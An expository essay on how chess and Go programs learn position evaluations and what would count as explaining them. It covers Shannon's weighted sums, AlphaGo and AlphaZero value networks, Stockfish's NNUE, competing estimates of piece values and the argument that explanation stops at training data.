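# What Counts as Explaining a Learned Evaluation in Chess and Go Programs

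## How game programs learn to score positions

In chess and Go, an evaluation is the number a program gives a position to show who stands better and by how much. Chess programs, or engines, usually give it in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), so +150 centipawns means White stands better by about a pawn and a half. In Go, where two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, the number is usually the chance of winning.

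To choose a move, a program looks some way ahead, evaluates the positions it could reach, and plays the move that leads to the best one. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes this design. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) identifies the same two parts, a search function and an evaluation function, in Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

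For decades, people set the numbers in a program's evaluation by hand, such as making a queen worth nine pawns. Current programs learn these numbers, and often the only argument for a learned number is that it agrees with the average result of many games. Whether that agreement explains the number depends on what kind of number it is and how the program learned it.

### Perfect play and estimates

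Chess has no element of chance and no hidden information, so, as Shannon noted, every position belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. This result under perfect play is the position's game-theoretic value, which can be written as +1, −1 or 0.

A few games have a simple formula for telling who wins from a given position. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, one writes the size of each pile in binary, with the digits aligned in columns. If every column holds an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. Nobody has such a formula for chess. In principle a machine could play out every line to the end and work backwards, but Shannon put the number of lines from the starting position at 10^120. At one line per microsecond, the first move would take more than 10^90 years. Exact values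 are known only for endings with very few pieces, which programmers have solved and stored in tablebases.

An evaluation runs over a more or less continuous range. Shannon thought this was appropriate because a player who is a queen ahead has an easy win, while a player who is one pawn ahead may have a very difficult one. If both positions are wins, the difference between them matters only to players who make mistakes.

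*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the Go program AlphaGo, distinguishes two values for a position s. The first, v\*(s), is the outcome under perfect play. The second, vᵖ(s), is the expected outcome when both players choose their moves by some policy p, a rule that assigns probabilities to moves. The researchers ideally wanted v\*, but they trained their program to estimate vᵖ for the strongest policy they had.

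A position's result with best play can differ from the average result of actual games, even at the first move. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* that most experts believe chess is a draw with best play. But when they had AlphaZero play itself thousands of times, White scored 51.8% of the points at one second per move and 50.8% at one minute per move. Only the thinking time differed between the two sets of games.

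Stockfish, the leading chess engine for ordinary processors, now builds this dependence into its scoring units. An evaluation of +1 used to mean an advantage of one pawn. Since version 15.1, it has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. The conversion is based on games that the engine played against itself at 60 seconds a side plus 0.6 seconds a move, and according to the Stockfish documentation, the conversion curves will shift as engines get stronger. Stockfish uses the same scale for exact knowledge, reporting a score close to +200 when it finds a forced route into a won tablebase ending.

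### Weighted sums, value networks and NNUE

The oldest kind of evaluation is linear. It counts things on the board, multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the products. In Shannon's illustration, where each word below stands for White's count minus Black's, the evaluation is

A chess program can score a position by adding 9 points for each queen, 5 for each rook, 3 for each knight or bishop, 1 for each pawn, 200 for the king and 0.1 for each legal move, then subtracting 0.5 for each weak pawn. The full formula includes further terms.

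Mobility is the number of legal moves. Weak pawns are doubled, backward or isolated ones, which are hard to defend. The king is worth 200 so that checkmate outweighs everything else. If White has a queen where Black has a rook and three pawns, and all else is equal, the formula gives 9 − 5 − 3 = +1.

Chess engines scored positions with a weighted sum of features for more than sixty years, while the list of features grew. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish as using handcrafted features in such a sum, including king safety, pawn structure, and piece values that differ between the middlegame and the endgame. Stockfish's developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Anyone can look up the value that a program of this kind gives a queen.

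A value network is a neural network trained to predict the result of a game from a position. It takes the raw board, passes it through many layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step after each, and outputs one number, v. AlphaZero, the subject of the 2017 paper, starts with random weights and plays games against itself. The rules determine the result z of each game: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error (z − v)², and another term in the training objective trains a policy output, which proposes moves.

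AlphaGo's designers compared their value network with an older method, which estimates vᵖ for a position by playing the game out from there many times with policy p and averaging the results. The network came close to the accuracy of such playouts by their strongest policy, with 15,000 times less computation. But no weight in the network belongs to any one feature of the position. So in chess, anyone who wants to know what a value network assigns to a queen has to test it indirectly, for instance by taking the queen off the board and recording how v changes.

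NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", is a compromise between the two designs. Yu Nasu invented it for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and the Stockfish team adopted it in August 2020. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes the early version, whose input is a list of yes-or-no entries, each standing for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and my queen is on d4". The 64 king squares, 64 squares for the other piece and ten piece types (five for each side) give, with some unused padding, 41,024 entries. The program uses two such lists, one from each king's point of view. Each entry has a column of 256 learned numbers, and the first layer adds up the columns whose entries are "yes".

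An ordinary move changes only two entries in a list, or three if it is a capture. The program can therefore subtract one or two columns and add another, instead of recomputing the whole sum as a conventional network would. The resulting 512 numbers pass through two small layers of 32 units each, which produce a single score. Even here the queen has no single weight, because from each king's point of view a player's own queen has about four thousand columns of 256 numbers, one column for each pair of king square and queen square.

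The early NNUE learned from evaluations that the older, handcrafted Stockfish had produced after searching ahead, not directly from the results of games. It therefore inherited a good deal from weights that people had chosen. The Stockfish team removed the handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1. For version 19, released in September 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions. A strong network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns from self-play, had rescored all of these positions, and its scores served as the training targets.

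### What search adds

A count of pieces is badly misleading in the middle of an exchange. When White's queen takes Black's, the count puts White nine pawns ahead until Black recaptures. Shannon proposed calculating moves until the position was quiet and applying the formula only then.

The rule for combining the results is minimax. White picks the move with the highest score, assuming that Black will answer with the reply that makes the score lowest. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. After Black's best replies, White's moves score +1, −7 and −6. White therefore picks the first of the three, and the position as a whole gets the score +1.

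Many engines use alpha-beta search, which saves most of the work by skipping lines that cannot affect the result. If White already has a move worth +1 and Black has a reply that holds another move to −7, the engine can discard that other move without examining Black's remaining replies. Plaat calculates that, in the best case, alpha-beta needs to examine only about a thousand end positions in a tree with a million. AlphaZero instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows promising lines, evaluates the position at the end of each with the network, and averages those evaluations for each move. In 2017, AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. On the fastest current hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million a second.

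Search produces a second score for the same position, and this is the one a user sees. It can be a much better forecast of the result than a simple count of material. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) compared the two using training games that had been cut off at a maximum length, some of which the experimenters played on to learn the real outcome. It rated the forecasts made at the cutoff by Brier score, which measures squared error in the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. Late in training, the searched value scored 0.193 and the material count 0.388. Earlier in training the gap was small, 0.444 against 0.491. The searched value also depends on a trained network, so these figures do not isolate the contribution of search. A learned weight is part of the evaluation applied at the end of each line, before search combines the results.

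### Why squared error produces an average

Suppose a network gives the same output v to n training positions, because it cannot tell them apart, and suppose the games from those positions ended with results z₁, …, zₙ. The total squared error is

L(v) = (z₁ − v)² + … + (zₙ − v)².

The slope of L is −2[(z₁ − v) + … + (zₙ − v)], which is zero only when v = (z₁ + … + zₙ)/n. Since L curves upwards everywhere, this is the minimum, so the best output is the mean result. With three wins and a loss, the mean is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and the total error is 3. An output of 0 or 1 would give a total error of 4.

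If the designers had minimised the absolute difference between z and v instead of its square, the best output for the same four games would have been the median, +1.

The derivation requires only that the positions give the network the same input. The early NNUE had no input for the right to castle, a special move that brings the king to safety, so two positions that differed only in that right got the same evaluation, whatever the right was worth. Real networks only approximate the mean, because the same weights are used for millions of positions and adjusting them for one group changes the evaluations of others.

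A network can also tell positions apart too well. When Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's value network on complete human games, it memorised how particular games had ended. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They fixed this by generating 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and the two errors were then 0.226 and 0.234. The training data therefore affects which positions share an average, as do the inputs.

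### A game of tokens

A much smaller game allows every number to be exact. Two players hold a and b tokens. They toss a fair coin, the loser of the toss gives up a token, and a player with none left loses the game. There are no decisions, so perfect play and ordinary play coincide. Write P(a,b) for the first player's chance of winning. Each toss leads with equal probability to one of two smaller positions, so

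P(a,b) = ½P(a−1,b) + ½P(a,b−1), with P(a,0) = 1 and P(0,b) = 0.

When both players hold the same number, symmetry gives ½. The rest follows step by step:

- P(2,1) = ½P(1,1) + ½P(2,0) = ¼ + ½ = 3/4
- P(3,1) = ½P(2,1) + ½P(3,0) = 3/8 + ½ = 7/8
- P(3,2) = ½P(2,2) + ½P(3,1) = ¼ + 7/16 = 11/16

| First player's tokens | Opponent has 1 | Opponent has 2 | Opponent has 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
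| 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/16 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 11/16 | 1/2 |

An extra token at (1,1) raises the first player's chance of winning by 0.25, from 1/2 to 3/4. At (2,2) it raises the chance by 0.1875, from 1/2 to 11/16. If the players always made two tosses from (2,1) and four from (3,2), the first player would win by taking at least half of them. Taking more than half and taking fewer than half are equally likely, so the extra token adds half the probability of an even split. That probability is 1/2 for two tosses and 3/8 for four. Even splits become less likely as the number of tosses grows, so the extra token adds less.

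A program that is given only the lead, a − b, cannot distinguish (2,1) from (3,2). If it is trained by squared error on level positions and these two positions, with z equal to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, it learns the mean of the two positions' values. When the two are equally common, that mean is 0.719, which is 0.219 above the value of a level position. When (2,1) occurs three times as often as (3,2), the difference is 0.234. Both differences are correct averages, but neither equals the worth of a token in any position of the game.

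### Three questions about a learned weight

Suppose the program ends up with a weight of 0.219 per token of lead. Someone who asks why may be asking why training produced that weight. Training adjusted the weight to reduce the squared error over a particular mix of positions, and with another mix it would have been 0.234.

They may instead want to know why the weight is accurate, that is, why an extra token improves the chance of winning by roughly this much. The answer is about the game and the even splits, and it would be true even if nobody had ever trained a program.

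Or they may want to know what the program does with the weight. Here it multiplies the weight by the lead and adds a half, which anyone can see from the formula.

The difference between showing that a learned evaluation works and explaining its weights is clearer in chess. In the first large test in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the version with an early NNUE network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. This is strong evidence that the new evaluation is better than the old one, but it doesn't explain why any weight has the size it has. It is also hard to establish how a weight is used in a network with more than ten million of them. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes, simple models that try to read a human concept such as mobility from a network's internal activity. They caution that the method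 measures correlation, not causation. A successful probe shows that information about mobility is present in the network, but the network might not use it when it computes v.

The queen's value of nine pawns raises all three questions. Shannon listed the figure among principles that "only have a kind of statistical validity", and later researchers have estimated piece values from the results of self-play games. The nine cannot be the game-theoretic value of any position, because under perfect play a position is a win, a draw or a loss. There are several possible answers to what would explain it. One is that the games themselves are the explanation and there is nothing further to find. Another is an explanation in terms of concepts that players already have, such as the queen's mobility. A researcher who studies networks might look for the computation that turns a queen on the board into a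 higher output. The most demanding answer is that the nine must be derived from the rules of chess, as the token's 0.25 follows from the toss of a coin.

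## What a piece value is an average of

*PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) traces the piece values that Shannon used, with the queen at nine pawns, to the Modenese School, a group of 18th-century Italian writers. Researchers have since recalculated the values from large collections of games, and most put the queen between nine and ten pawns, though one recent method puts it at about five.

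These researchers measured piece value in different ways. It can be the weight that best predicts results from the material on the board, the number of pawns that makes a fair trade for the piece, or the drop in an engine's score when someone removes the piece from the board. Each is an average over many positions and depends on which positions are included, who was playing and what unit the score uses.

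### Predicting results from material

Tomašev and colleagues estimated piece values from AlphaZero's results without looking inside its network. They took positions from 10,000 games that AlphaZero had played against itself at one second per move. For each position they counted how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side had than the other. They then predicted the result with the formula

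g = tanh(w₀ + w₁·pawns + w₂·knights + w₃·bishops + w₄·rooks + w₅·queens).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the prediction between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). The researchers chose the weights that gave the smallest squared error, then divided each by the pawn's weight. This made a knight worth 3.05 pawns, a bishop 3.33, a rook 5.63 and a queen 9.5. These weights are parameters of a simple model of AlphaZero's games, not of AlphaZero itself, although other researchers have fitted similar formulas to the output of its value network.

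The team did the same for nine versions of chess with altered rules, training a new AlphaZero for each. Some of the values moved a long way:

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns may always advance two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
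| Pawns may also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The queen moves the same way in all five games. In the last two the pawn is stronger, and since the pawn is the unit, every other piece is worth less. If that were the only cause, all four pieces would shrink by the same factor. With sideways pawns the knight and bishop fall to 59% of their classical values, the rook to 53% and the queen to 62%, so the stronger pawn explains most of the drop but not all of it. The stalemate rule changes no piece's moves, only the result when a player has no legal move and is not in check, yet the rook loses 0.87 of a pawn. The published values have no margins of error, so some of these differences may be noise. Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating the table as a gold standard, because AlphaZero's games are less varied than human games and tend to last longer. Droste and Fürnkranz, who used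 self-play to learn piece values for three other variants, also found values quite different from those of standard chess.

Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, fitted nearly the same model to games between people. The method, logistic regression, uses the curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and tanh is that curve stretched to run from −1 to +1. The data were one randomly chosen position from each of about four million games played in 2013 and 2014 on Lichess, a free chess server. Pav also included the players' ratings, which measure playing strength, so a piece's value can be expressed as the rating lead that would have the same effect. A lead of 400 rating points corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning, leaving draws aside. In Pav's preferred sample of about three million positions, a pawn was worth 68 rating points, a knight 195, a bishop 214, a rook 311 and a queen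 650. Measured in pawns, the last four are worth 2.9, 3.2, 4.6 and 9.6. Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues (2023), in *On The Value of Chess Squares*, quote similar values of 3.16, 3.28, 4.93 and 9.82 from another study on Lichess.

### Fair trades

The chess grandmaster Larry Kaufman used a different method in a 1999 *Chess Life* article. He started with about 925,000 games and kept the nearly 300,000 in which both players were rated at least 2300, which is master level. He searched these for imbalances, such as a rook against a knight and two pawns, and compared the players' scores with the scores their ratings predicted. An imbalance was a fair trade if neither side scored better than its ratings predicted. To exclude temporary imbalances, he required each one to last for three full moves. He also required at least three pawns on the board and at least three off it.

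A queen, for example, turned out to be a fair trade for a rook, a knight or unpaired bishop, and one and a half pawns. If a rook is worth 5 pawns and a knight or unpaired bishop 3¼, the queen is worth 5 + 3¼ + 1½ = 9¾.

Kaufman also gave a bonus of half a pawn for the bishop pair, which a player has when they have both bishops and the opponent does not. Timoshchenko had already argued from a database of games that the pair has a value of its own, and Sturman (1996) had studied bishops and knights in more than 350,000 games. Kaufman found that a single bishop and a knight are worth the same to within a fiftieth of a pawn, so all of the bishop's average advantage comes from the pair. One explanation is that two knights can guard the same squares, while two bishops cannot because they stand on opposite colours.

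This probably explains a small disagreement between the tables. The formulas of Pav and of Tomašev and colleagues have one weight for a bishop and no term for the pair, so any bonus for the pair has to be included in the weight of each bishop. In both, the bishop is worth about 0.3 of a pawn more than the knight, which is between zero and Kaufman's half-pawn bonus for the pair.

Other values in Kaufman's data depend on what else is on the board. A rook is worth 1¾ pawns more than a knight or single bishop on average, but only 1½ more while all the queens and rooks remain, and slightly more than 2 once the queens and a pair of rooks are gone. For each pawn a player has above five, Kaufman suggested adding a sixteenth of a pawn to the value of each of that player's knights and subtracting an eighth from each rook. Rooks lose value because pawns block the open files they need.

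### Taking a piece off the board

A third kind of estimate uses an engine's scores instead of game results. Gupta and colleagues trained a network to predict Stockfish's score for positions from grandmaster games, given only the colour, type and square of one piece. Many of its outputs agreed with what players already believed. Knights scored poorly in the corners and better near the opponent's side, and pawns gained value once they passed the fourth rank. But a network with those inputs can only learn the average score of positions that contain such a piece. A player with a knight deep in enemy territory is often attacking with other pieces too, so the knight's estimated value includes the effect of the rest of the attack.

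Tang and colleagues isolated the piece by removing it. If E(P) is the engine's score for a position P, the value of a piece x is

v(x) = E(P) − E(P without x).

Stockfish 17 searched each position to a depth of 20, with and without the piece being valued. The main dataset covers 533,540 positions from classical games that grandmasters played in 2023, and has about 12 million piece values. It leaves out kings and any piece whose removal would make the position illegal. Each type of piece gets its median value, averaged over White and Black and then divided by the pawn's value.

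| Estimate | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional table | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Fair trades between masters | 3.25 | 3.25, plus 0.5 for the pair | 5 | 9.75 |
| Results of AlphaZero's self-play | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Results of human games on Lichess | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| Removal, scored by Stockfish 17 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

The removal method gives a rook a value barely higher than a bishop's, and gives a queen little more than half the value that the other methods do.

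Piece values also vary widely around their medians. Tang and colleagues trained networks to predict the removal value, and the best network that received only the piece's type, colour and square was wrong by 78 centipawns on average. A network that also received a compressed description of the whole board was wrong by 65. In one comparison, the network with the board description valued a black bishop on g7 at 453 centipawns when White's pawns blocked its diagonal and at 950 when it was helping an attack. The simpler networks valued the bishop at 539 in both positions.

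### Why the positions matter

Many positions from real games occur in the middle of an exchange, when a lead in material may last only one move. When Pav removed every position in which the next move was a capture, the queen's value rose from 479 rating points to 650 and the pawn's only from 60 to 68, so the queen went from 8.0 pawns to 9.6. The filter is crude because it also removes positions where players capture more material to turn a lead into a win. Without it, though, the queen's traditional value of nine pawns would have looked too high rather than slightly too low.

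Sampling error is tiny compared with the effect of filtering. Pav's 95% confidence interval for the queen ran from about 645 to 653 points, and the unfiltered figure lies far outside it. Pav concluded that such intervals were misleading and did not report them for the later results.

Pav found that pieces generally become more valuable as a game goes on. The value of a pawn, the unit for all other piece values, is also an average over very different pawns. According to Kaufman, a pawn on the edge of the board is worth about 15% less than a normal one because it can capture in only one direction. Pav found that a passed pawn, one that no enemy pawn can stop, is worth almost exactly as much as a knight when it is one step from promotion. When Pav gave passed pawns their own terms in the model, the value of an ordinary pawn fell.

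An estimated piece value can also depend on how the material came to be missing. A better player is more likely to win and also more likely to have captured something along the way. Without ratings in the model, the captured piece's estimated value would include part of the effect of skill, which is why Pav and Kaufman both adjusted for ratings. Pav also corrected for noise in the ratings as a measure of skill, which changed the queen's value by less than 1%. AlphaZero's games avoid the problem because the same program plays both sides.

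A player may also have given up the material on purpose, in return for an attack or faster development. Suppose losing a pawn for nothing lowers a player's expected score from 0.50 to 0.36, and half of the players who are a pawn down have full compensation. Their average score is then 0.43, so the measured drop is only half of what the pawn is worth. Kaufman assumed a similar rate of compensation when converting a pawn into about 200 rating points, and called the assumption "fair but arbitrary". The distortion could be larger for a queen, because players who simply lose one often resign, and those who play on are the most likely to have compensation.

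The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Kaufman's statistics favoured the queen by about a quarter of a pawn more than masters' opinions did. Kaufman's explanation was that masters usually write about positions with safe kings, but in actual games a queen often faces other pieces when the kings are exposed to checks, which helps the queen.

Removal avoids most of this, since the two positions are identical except for the piece. Pav recommended a similar experiment, in which programs would play on from random positions with and without a piece, but left it for later research. But removing a piece can help its owner: in one opening that Tang and colleagues analysed, taking away White's pawn on a2 frees the rook behind it, so the pawn seems to be worth very little. The method also values each piece separately, although removing one changes what the others are worth. Shapley values, which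 divide credit among several contributors, are meant to address this problem. The result also depends on the engine that scores the positions.

However, compensation cannot explain why removal gives the queen such a low value. If players who are a queen down often have something in return, the value estimated from results should be too low and the value from removal should be higher, but Tang and colleagues found the opposite.

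### The effect of the scale

Their own explanation is that Stockfish now ties its unit to winning chances, and a player who has already lost a knight has few of those left to lose. The curve that Gupta and colleagues use to turn an advantage into a probability of winning illustrates the effect:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−p/4)),

where p is the advantage in pawns. Here E can stand for the expected score, with a win as 1 and a draw as a half. In a level position p = 0 and E = 0.50. For a player who is one pawn down, E = 1/(1 + 10^0.25) = 0.36, so the pawn cost 0.14. For a player who is nine pawns down, E is below 0.01, so the queen cost 0.49. On this scale the queen is worth 0.49/0.14, or about 3.5 pawns, even though the calculation began by assuming that it was worth nine.

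The answer also depends on who was ahead before the piece disappeared. With pieces worth 1, 3, 5 and 9, the same curve gives these losses of expected score:

| Before the loss, the player is | Pawn | Knight | Rook | Queen | Queen in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pawns ahead | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 9.2 |
| Level | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 3.5 |
| 3 pawns behind | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 2.5 |

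A player who is three pawns ahead can lose a pawn and still be ahead, but not the queen. If the player is three pawns behind, they were probably losing before they lost anything more.

Results-based methods avoid this compression because they add up the weighted pieces first and then apply the S-shaped curve to the total. Pav and Tomašev et al. both do this, so the curve does not flatten their queen values of 9.6 and 9.5.

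It is less certain that the same effect produced the queen's removal value of 5.14. A change of unit helps explain why removing a pawn typically lowered the score by about 154 centipawns rather than 100, but it cannot by itself explain the queen's value, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the ratio of queen to pawn unchanged. For the queen to shrink relative to the pawn, scores must flatten out as an advantage grows. The value of 5.14 lies between 3.5 and 9, which would fit scores that flatten partway. But from a level position the curve also lowers the knight to 2.5 pawns, while Tang and colleagues measured 3.29. Flattening is a good explanation for the low rook and queen values, but it does not reproduce the whole table, and Tang and colleagues propose it only as a hypothesis.

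### The strength of the players

The slope of the curve depends on the players as well as on the game. According to *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), players' average results plotted against an engine's scores follow an almost perfectly logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−av)) for a score v. The factor a adjusts for differences between engines, such as whether they count a queen as 9 or 10.

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan explains in *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018) that an extra pawn matters little to a beginner and a great deal to a world champion. He fitted a curve relating engine scores to expected results, using more than 100,000 moves from games in which both players were rated within 10 points of 2000, the level of a strong club player. For them, an engine score of +1 was worth about as much as a rating lead of 150 points, or an expected score of about 70%. The slope of the curve changes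 with the players' rating. The University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025) add that at the 2000 level the curve levels off at about 0.975 instead of 1, because players sometimes fail to win even with a huge advantage. They also caution that the fit looks better than it should, because it treats positions from the same game as independent.

Estimates of what a pawn is worth in rating points therefore vary. Pav's is 68, for Lichess players rated at least 1200. The curve of Gupta and colleagues implies 100, because 10^(p/4) equals 10^(100p/400). Regan's is 150, and Kaufman's, for masters, is 200. The human estimates rise with the strength of the players, as expected, but they also differ in how they treat compensation. Pav's is for an actual pawn, and the player who lost it may have got something in return. Regan's is for a net advantage of one pawn in the engine's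 evaluation, which already allows for any compensation. Kaufman's includes a correction for compensation.

Greater skill probably doesn't raise the value of every piece by exactly the same factor, so the number of pawns a queen is worth probably varies with the level of play. Tang and colleagues cite the view that knights are more dangerous in fast games, because their moves are harder to foresee under time pressure. Winning chances also depend on who is playing, so an engine that reports them must assume some standard of play. AlphaZero is trained on the results of its own games, so its estimates always assume its own current strength.

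### Ranking positions or measuring distances

Gomboc (2004), in *Tuning Evaluation Functions by Maximizing Concordance*, raises a more basic objection to reading these numbers as amounts. A minimax search uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the differences between them. If an engine cubed every final score, turning 1, 3 and 9 into 1, 27 and 729, a plain minimax search would still choose the same moves. In measurement theory, the scores form an ordinal scale, like places in a race, rather than an interval scale, like dates, on which equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. *Sliding-Scale Problems* makes the same point about commercial engines, which can reshape the scores they display without playing differently, as long as the order of the moves stays the same.

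Gomboc recognises that working programs use their scores as more than rankings. They add and subtract terms, and skip lines of play when a difference in score exceeds some threshold. He concedes that the scale is nearly an interval scale in practice between −200 and +200 centipawns, where most of the important decisions fall.

The argument also depends on minimax. AlphaZero's search instead averages the values of the positions it reaches, and stretching those values can change which move has the higher average. Suppose one move leads to two positions worth 0 and 0.9, and another leads to two positions worth 0.4 each. The first move has the higher average, 0.45 against 0.40. If the program took the square root of every value, the positions would keep their order, but the averages would become 0.47 and 0.63, putting the second move ahead.

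Even with minimax, the freedom to rescale applies to the total score and not to the weights of the pieces. With the traditional weights, two rooks are worth 10 and a queen 9, so a program that counts only material rates the rooks higher. Cubing the totals keeps that order, but cubing the weights makes two rooks worth 250 and a queen 729, so the program would give up both rooks for a queen. The ranking of positions therefore limits the ratios between pieces, and Kaufman's fair trades are limits of this kind. However, they do not all lead to the same ratio. In Kaufman's data, a queen is as good as two rooks when each side still has at least two knights or bishops, but once those are gone, the queen needs nearly an extra pawn to equal the rooks.

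## The view that explanation stops at the data and the training

The language model GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after the word "Barack". A full account of why the two words go together would include the 2008 election and the history that led to it, none of which is inside the network. GPT-2 learned from text in which "Obama" usually followed "Barack", and an explanation of its prediction has to take that empirical regularity as given.

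One version of the view that explanation stops at the data treats a fact such as "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact, with no further explanation to find. In 2025, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, expected to treat the queen's value this way, though they now think that such facts can be derived. Another version holds that training causes the number, and that nobody needs a further reason once they know how the training went.

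### The case for brute facts

Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has no theory of gravity. To explain the model's predictions, a researcher needs both facts as premises. Deriving them from gravity would be better physics, but it would add nothing to an explanation of the model, which doesn't derive them. The search for deeper reasons could also take far more effort than training the model did, because there is always another reason to look for.

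A chess program that multiplies its lead in queens by nine is a similar case. Nothing in the program derives the nine from how a queen moves. On this argument, an explanation of the program's choices can start from the nine, just as an explanation of GPT-2 can start from "Barack Obama".

GPT-2's text came from a world that nobody can reconstruct from the network, whereas AlphaZero's games came from the rules of chess and its own play, so whatever made its queens worth 9.5 pawns was present in the computation. Also, if a reliable pattern were enough to end an inquiry, researchers could stop investigating a model once it behaved honestly in every test.

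### Moves with no reason except that they win

Endgame databases, or tablebases, provide a better argument for brute facts within chess. As Plaat describes, programmers usually build them by retrograde analysis, which works backwards from the end of the game. For a given set of pieces, the program

1. lists every legal position and marks those in which Black is checkmated;
2. marks the positions in which White can move to a marked position;
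3. marks the positions in which every Black move leads to a marked position;
4. repeats the last two steps until there is nothing left to mark.

The marked positions are White's wins, and the round in which the program marked each one gives the number of moves to mate. The program uses no concept of a threat, a plan or a well-placed piece. People can often describe a database move in such terms, for instance as driving the enemy king towards the edge. Sometimes a move fits no such description, and the only reason for it seems to be that it works. Plaat notes that correct play in these endings can look artificial and include counter-intuitive moves.

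ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) describes an extreme case, in which White has a king, rook and knight against a king and two knights and needs 262 moves to mate. The title gives the number of positions with these pieces and White to move, and White wins about 70% of them. In this one, White's only winning first move is a quiet king move, made when no piece is under attack, and eleven of White's first fourteen moves are the only ones that keep the win. If Black's king stood on a1 instead of b1, mate would take 121 moves. If it stood on a2, b2 or c1, the position would be a draw. For dozens of moves at a time, White seems to make no progress. ChessBase thought it quite likely that nobody would ever understand the moves. Researchers have since found longer wins. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives records of 549 moves with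 seven pieces and 584 with eight, though the eight-piece record covers only endings without pawns.

Rules of thumb can do badly even in very simple endings. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) compares two networks for the ending of king and rook against king. One used hand-derived rules about the position and could force mate from only 8.66% of the 175,168 legal positions. The other looked up the distance to mate in a table and could force mate from all of them, in at most 16 moves. With a queen in place of the rook, the figures were 29.16% and 100%. But chess beginners learn simple methods for winning both endings, so the low figures are evidence only against those particular rules.

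Even the 262-move win follows from the rules of chess, so it is not an empirical regularity in the way that "Barack Obama" is. Retrograde analysis derives the win by checking every alternative, and the winning move has a reason, which is that every other move allows Black to reach a draw. Spelled out in full, that reason is far too long for anyone to follow. Endgame databases therefore support only the claim that some facts about chess may have no short explanation, which is narrower than the claim the brute-fact view needs. The example also concerns the result of one position, whereas a piece value is an average over millions of positions.

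### A table with no pattern

The limiting case is a function chosen at random. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each of 1,000 positions in an invented game is a win (1) or a loss (0), giving a table of 1,000 bits. There are 2^1000 possible tables but fewer than 2^990 computer programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program can print at most one table. So fewer than one table in a thousand can be described by a program more than ten bits shorter than the table itself. For almost any table, the only explanation of why position 417 is a win is that the coin fell that way.

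The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A random table has nearly the highest complexity possible, but ARC points out in an overview of its research that everything important about the table fits in one sentence, which is that it is random. That is enough to predict the table's average. If 1,000 coin tosses decide the wins and losses in the table, the share of wins should be close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. If the share turns out to be 0.513, the randomness explains the 0.5, but there is no good reason for the remaining 0.013.

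An average can therefore have a short explanation even when the individual cases have none. Someone could accept that nobody will ever understand the 262-move win and still expect to learn why an extra queen usually wins.

Chess is also very far from the limiting case. Given a great deal of time and memory, a short program can generate all 17.8 billion entries of the database described above from the rules of the game, whereas no short program could generate a random table of that size.

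### Training as the cause

The causal version of the view does not depend on randomness. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) observes that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn to understand this code, but even experts have only a shallow understanding of the connections the network ends up with. The paper concludes that, for now, the best way to understand networks is through the rules by which they develop and learn, and conjectures that the same may be true of brains.

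On this view, a chess program's weight for the queen has its value because a certain procedure adjusted it in certain games. For the simplest learning programs, anyone can follow that procedure in full.

### Temporal-difference learning

One way to train an evaluation is to wait for the result of each game and move every prediction towards it. Temporal-difference learning instead adjusts each prediction towards the next one. If a program estimates its chance of winning at 60% and two moves later at 80%, the first estimate was probably too low, and the program can correct it without the game's result.

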